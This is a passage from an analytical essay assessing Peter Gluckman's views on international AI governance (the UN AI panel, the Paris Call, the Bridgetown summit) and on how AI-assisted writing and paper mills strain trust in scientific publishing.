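The UN's AI panel also combines the two tracks of diplomacy, since governments created it but do not control what it writes. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the dispute over this choice in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He says developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer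 countries opposed any channel for political influence. On the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summaries for policymakers, and a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel can work much faster, but governments have less of a stake in its findings.

Oweke found other weaknesses in the panel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for it, so its members have to write most of their own rules. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, although nearly everyone in the negotiations wanted to keep the panel independent of such firms. But excluding industry altogether would deprive the panel of knowledge about the companies' models that outsiders don't have.

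The vote on the members is the best evidence for Gluckman's pessimism. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay and the United States voting against and the United States calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A majority can appoint scientists over American objections but can't make the American government act on their reports. More agreement about the facts might not change that if the objection is to the UN having any role.

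### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten AI companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government's version a day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but lists nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

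The declaration brings together several things Gluckman had asked for. A group of willing countries went ahead without waiting for everyone and promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared technical standards and a public repository of tools and results. Companies and a few research groups signed alongside heads of government, which is close to the new diplomacy between states, scientists and corporations that he and Turekian had called for. The signatories also stated his main premise, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

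The declaration's commitments are weak where they would burden developers most. Developers promised to install ways of shutting down their own models, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc noted that the signatories had set no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It also leaves out the United States and China, whose rivalry makes restraint hardest. A club of like-minded countries is easier to form because it excludes those that disagree, but those are the countries that matter most for AI.

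The list of companies is more surprising, because Gluckman tends to write about large technology companies as a single force that avoids regulation and pursues its own interests. In Paris, three leading American firms accepted commitments that their own government did not, while two of their competitors stayed away. The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Companies that favour limits may have selfish reasons, as DuPont did, but a diplomat who starts from interests can still negotiate with them.

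Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks. He wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the General Assembly that autumn, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

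The summit's other proposals fit Gluckman's argument better than the deadline does. Xinhua reported that participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of processors. That gives poorer countries a direct benefit for joining a safety effort, rather than relying on their concern for the commons. But few of these countries are likely to build the most powerful models soon, so the offer does little to sway the states that do. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so pressing those states will fall to his successor for most of the year he asked for.

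## AI and the trustworthiness of science, 2024 to 2026

A knowledge broker needs sound research to report, and a minister who acts on it needs voters who trust its source. From 2024 Gluckman spoke often about both needs. In *Trust in science*, his opening remarks to a workshop in Ispra, Italy, Gluckman (2024) said that a loss of trust in science must limit its use in collective decisions. Better brokers can't make up for the lack of either sound research or public trust. If many of the studies on a drug are fake, even an honest summary of them will mislead, and if voters think the researchers are corrupt, a government will struggle to use even a good summary.

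In *Sustaining the trustworthiness of science*, a speech he gave in Tokyo in July, Gluckman (2026) pointed out that people can trust something that doesn't deserve it, such as an online scam, or distrust something that does. His own emphasis shifted from whether people accept science towards whether it is sound. At Ispra he said that there were problems in the production of knowledge, but that institutions worked hard to root out misconduct and that this was not the day's main concern. In Tokyo he called the state of scientific publishing "intolerable", in large part because of AI.

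### Why trust is strained

In his Paris address of March 2025, Gluckman gave his fullest account of public distrust of science. He thought people object less to scientific knowledge than to science's position as an elite institution with a privileged say in what is true and what governments should do. Populists reject that privilege on principle, because they think truth lies with the people.

Covid made this worse. Gluckman said that politicians claimed to be "just following the science" when they were often following other agendas, and that the science of immunisation became confused with the politics of mandates. A minister who claims to be just following the science passes the decision and the blame to scientists, which is the opposite of what a knowledge broker intends. Some scientists also damaged their own credibility with dogmatic or self-interested statements, and too many left out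 their uncertainty. In Tokyo, Gluckman gave the example of masks, about which scientists had claimed more certainty than they had.

The last cause he gave was the speed of technological change. He argued that technology moves faster than societies can adapt, and that anxious people turn to strong leaders, some of whom attack elites.

Gluckman answers the critics of science by separating its principles from its institutions. The principles include observation, logic and review by expert peers, and they apply in every culture. The institutions are the universities, funders and journals that put these principles into practice, and he admits they have done harm as well as good. In his Tromsø lecture, *Honouring science's principles in a troubled world*, Gluckman (2025) also distinguishes the conduct of individual scientists from both. Separating the three lets him defend science while criticising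 a journal or a professor. But it protects science less than he suggests, because he counts expert review among the principles and only institutions can organise it, so if peer review breaks down, one of the principles fails too.

### What the trust survey found

Gluckman began the Tokyo speech by saying that surveys suggest no fundamental crisis of trust. He cited *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of 71,922 people. The survey used twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness to score each person's trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62, and no country's average was low.

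The details partly support Gluckman's account of the strain. People rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, and their openness lowest, at 3.33. About 57% thought most scientists were honest and 11% thought them dishonest, but only 42% believed that scientists pay attention to other people's views, which fits his complaint that scientists preach. People with populist attitudes to science also trusted scientists less. Political orientation was linked to trust in the United States and several European countries, but not clearly in most other countries, so he was right to confine his account mainly to Western democracies.

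Cologna and colleagues measured trust in science only once, so their survey neither confirms nor refutes what Gluckman said at Ispra, that the number of people who distrust science was growing and that trust in science had declined along with trust in other institutions. The survey ran from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to August 2023, which was too early to capture public reaction to large amounts of AI-written research.

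Gluckman's fallback argument is that a distrustful minority can disproportionately affect policy, and he cited climate change, fluoridation and vaccination as examples. Cologna and colleagues did not test this claim and could not rule it out.

### What AI adds

In *Science in transition*, a lecture given in Mumbai in March 2026, Gluckman listed pressure on peer review, uneven quality control and manipulation using AI as threats to confidence in the scientific record. A month later, he told the Academy of Sciences of Moldova that AI can advance science but "has enormously advanced fraud and bad science", and that suspect submissions were overwhelming major publishers (Gluckman, *Repositioning science within an uncertain and fractured world*, 2026).

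In his Tokyo speech, Gluckman explained how the damage happens. Universities and funders judge researchers largely by bibliometrics (counts of their papers and citations). This creates demand for paper mills, which write papers and get them published for a fee, and for predatory journals, which charge to publish papers without any real review. AI lets the mills write faster, and it also helps honest researchers produce more papers and grant applications, all of which need reviewers. Gluckman thought AI would inevitably take on some of the reviewing, though nobody had yet demonstrated its value there.

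In *Modern science*, an essay for Frontiers Policy Labs, Gluckman (2026) wrote that private companies were developing AI in a way that was "outpacing social comfort", and that this might test the public's acceptance of science even more than genetic modification had. People who dislike what a company does with AI may blame scientists in general, including those in public universities who had no part in it.

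The other worry is computing power, which increasingly determines who can do what research. Much of it belongs to companies in a few countries. Gluckman told his Moldovan audience that full technological independence was no longer possible for a country as small as New Zealand, and that inequalities between nations in scientific capability might grow again. In Mumbai he had noted that the Global South now publishes more papers than the developed world. Poorer countries could therefore fall behind in research capability soon after overtaking richer ones in the number of papers published.

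### How much of the literature AI has changed

Gluckman said in Tokyo that the number of AI-generated papers submitted to journals was growing exponentially, but gave no figures. Researchers have instead mostly measured the share of papers that people wrote or edited with AI's help.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts for words that language models overuse. They projected each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024 and compared the projection with the actual frequency. "Delves", for example, appeared 28 times as often as expected. By combining many such words, they estimated that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because some authors delete the telltale words. The estimate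 was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, and about 20% for the journals of Frontiers, which published Gluckman's essay.

The share has since grown. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, applied a more elaborate model to the full text of 207,111 papers and estimated the share at 54% for 2025. The estimate depends on how common the marker words would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. It stayed at or above 36% when they varied their assumptions, and reached about 80% in one version. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed any use of AI.

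None of this measures fraud. Nearly all the astronomers who disclosed using AI said they had used it for grammar, clarity or editing. Editing of this kind doesn't contaminate the scientific record and may make it easier to read. Gluckman's phrase "AI generated papers" does not distinguish it from buying a paper from a paper mill.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, came closer to measuring the health of science as a whole. They examined 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025 and looked for breaks in long-running trends after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged. But the use of technical terms kept rising as it had before, and the variety of vocabulary didn't change significantly in any discipline. Biomedical papers seemed to be converging on fewer topics, but much of this effect disappeared when the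 researchers removed standard phrases about things like licences and authors' contributions.

That is good evidence against the idea that AI has already made science shallow or uniform, but weaker evidence against Gluckman's main worry. An invented clinical trial with the right terms and section headings would score well on these measures. The study also covers only papers that reached a public archive, so it misses rejected papers that took up reviewers' time.

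As an example of that burden, Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. That was nominally enough, but Verma notes that much reviewing is done by graduate students and other junior researchers, nearly always unpaid. AI research is also growing fast, so AI-written papers can't account for the whole increase in submissions.

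About one in a hundred cancer papers showed signs of coming from a paper mill in the early 2000s, and nearly one in six did by 2022, according to Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*. Some of those papers may be genuine, but if the trend is even roughly right, most of the increase came before ChatGPT. This weakens Gluckman's claims about AI and strengthens his claim about incentives. Researchers were already buying fake papers because their careers rewarded it, and AI has made the papers cheaper to produce.

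### Whether the remedies fit

Gluckman wants to change the incentives, and in Tokyo he called a collective approach "well overdue". He wants the scientific community to govern itself better, and he wants stronger governance of research data, with privacy protections and public acceptance of how scientists use AI and big data. He would also train all scientists in ethics, communication and the relationship between science and policy, because most have no formal training in ethics.

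Changing incentives is the right remedy for paper mills, though Gluckman doesn't say what should replace counting papers. Training is a good way to address unstated uncertainty, since scientists can learn to explain what they don't know. It will do less about fraud, because a researcher who buys a paper already knows that doing so is wrong.

Gluckman's hopes for better science teaching in schools may also be too high. Cologna and colleagues found that people with a university education trusted scientists only very slightly more than others. But he wants schools to explain the scientific method, and they also found that people who trusted scientific methods tended to trust scientists.

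Other causes have no real remedy. Better training for scientists won't stop a politician from claiming that the science dictated a decision. Someone would have to say publicly that the science had left the politician a choice, and an academy could do that more safely than the government's own adviser. Scientists' self-governance also can't slow down a technology company.

Gluckman calls in his essay for strategies to limit inequality in computing power but doesn't offer any. In Moldova he advised small countries to specialise and form partnerships abroad. That is sensible, but it mostly helps them cope with the shortage. The shared regional processors proposed at the Bridgetown summit would address it more directly.

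### Whether science can govern itself

In Tokyo Gluckman compared science with air travel. Passengers trust an aeroplane partly because independent regulators check the manufacturer, the pilot and the air traffic controller, and can punish them. Public science, he said, is "almost entirely and largely informally self-regulated". The comparison seems to support having an outside regulator, but he defended self-regulation as essential. This may be because he feared, as he wrote in his essay, that political pressure would undermine it. His fear was reasonable, since a government that can punish bad research might also punish inconvenient research. But an outside body can investigate misconduct without judging whether a theory is right, as national boards in Denmark and Sweden already do.

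Self-governance is hardest when the rewards come from outside the group governing itself. A journal that charges authors for each article earns more by accepting more. A university that stops counting papers may fall in the rankings, and its young researchers may lose out when they apply for jobs at universities that still count them. Everyone might prefer fewer and better papers, but whoever changes first is at a disadvantage. States face the same free-rider problem over a global commons.

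Scientists have some power to change this because they sit on the committees that award grants and jobs. They could agree to read an applicant's five best papers and ignore the total number. Some funders are members of the ISC, which could bring them together to agree on such a rule but couldn't force them to follow it.

The ISC's most concrete project, which it is developing with publishers, is a set of "trust markers" that would identify journals with sound practices. Publishers know how journals work, but they also benefit from criteria that their own journals will pass. A journal's marker doesn't guarantee that any particular paper in it is trustworthy. Predatory journals also don't need a marker as long as hiring committees count their papers.

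Rules that depend on authors' honesty have worked badly so far. Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, reports an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, which found that about 0.1% disclosed the use of AI, although the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, had made non-disclosure grounds for retraction in August 2025. In November 2026 more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter promising to keep human judgement central and to put rigorous peer review first.

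The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, took a blunter approach and limited how many papers one person can submit, as Jones (2026) reported in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*. A cap will inconvenience some honest and prolific researchers, but it works whether or not authors tell the truth. It was also easier for arXiv to adopt than it would be for many journals, because arXiv doesn't charge authors, so it loses no income by turning papers away. Research funders also earn nothing from extra papers, and researchers want their money, so funders could make the ISC's trust markers matter by refusing to count work from journals that lack one.
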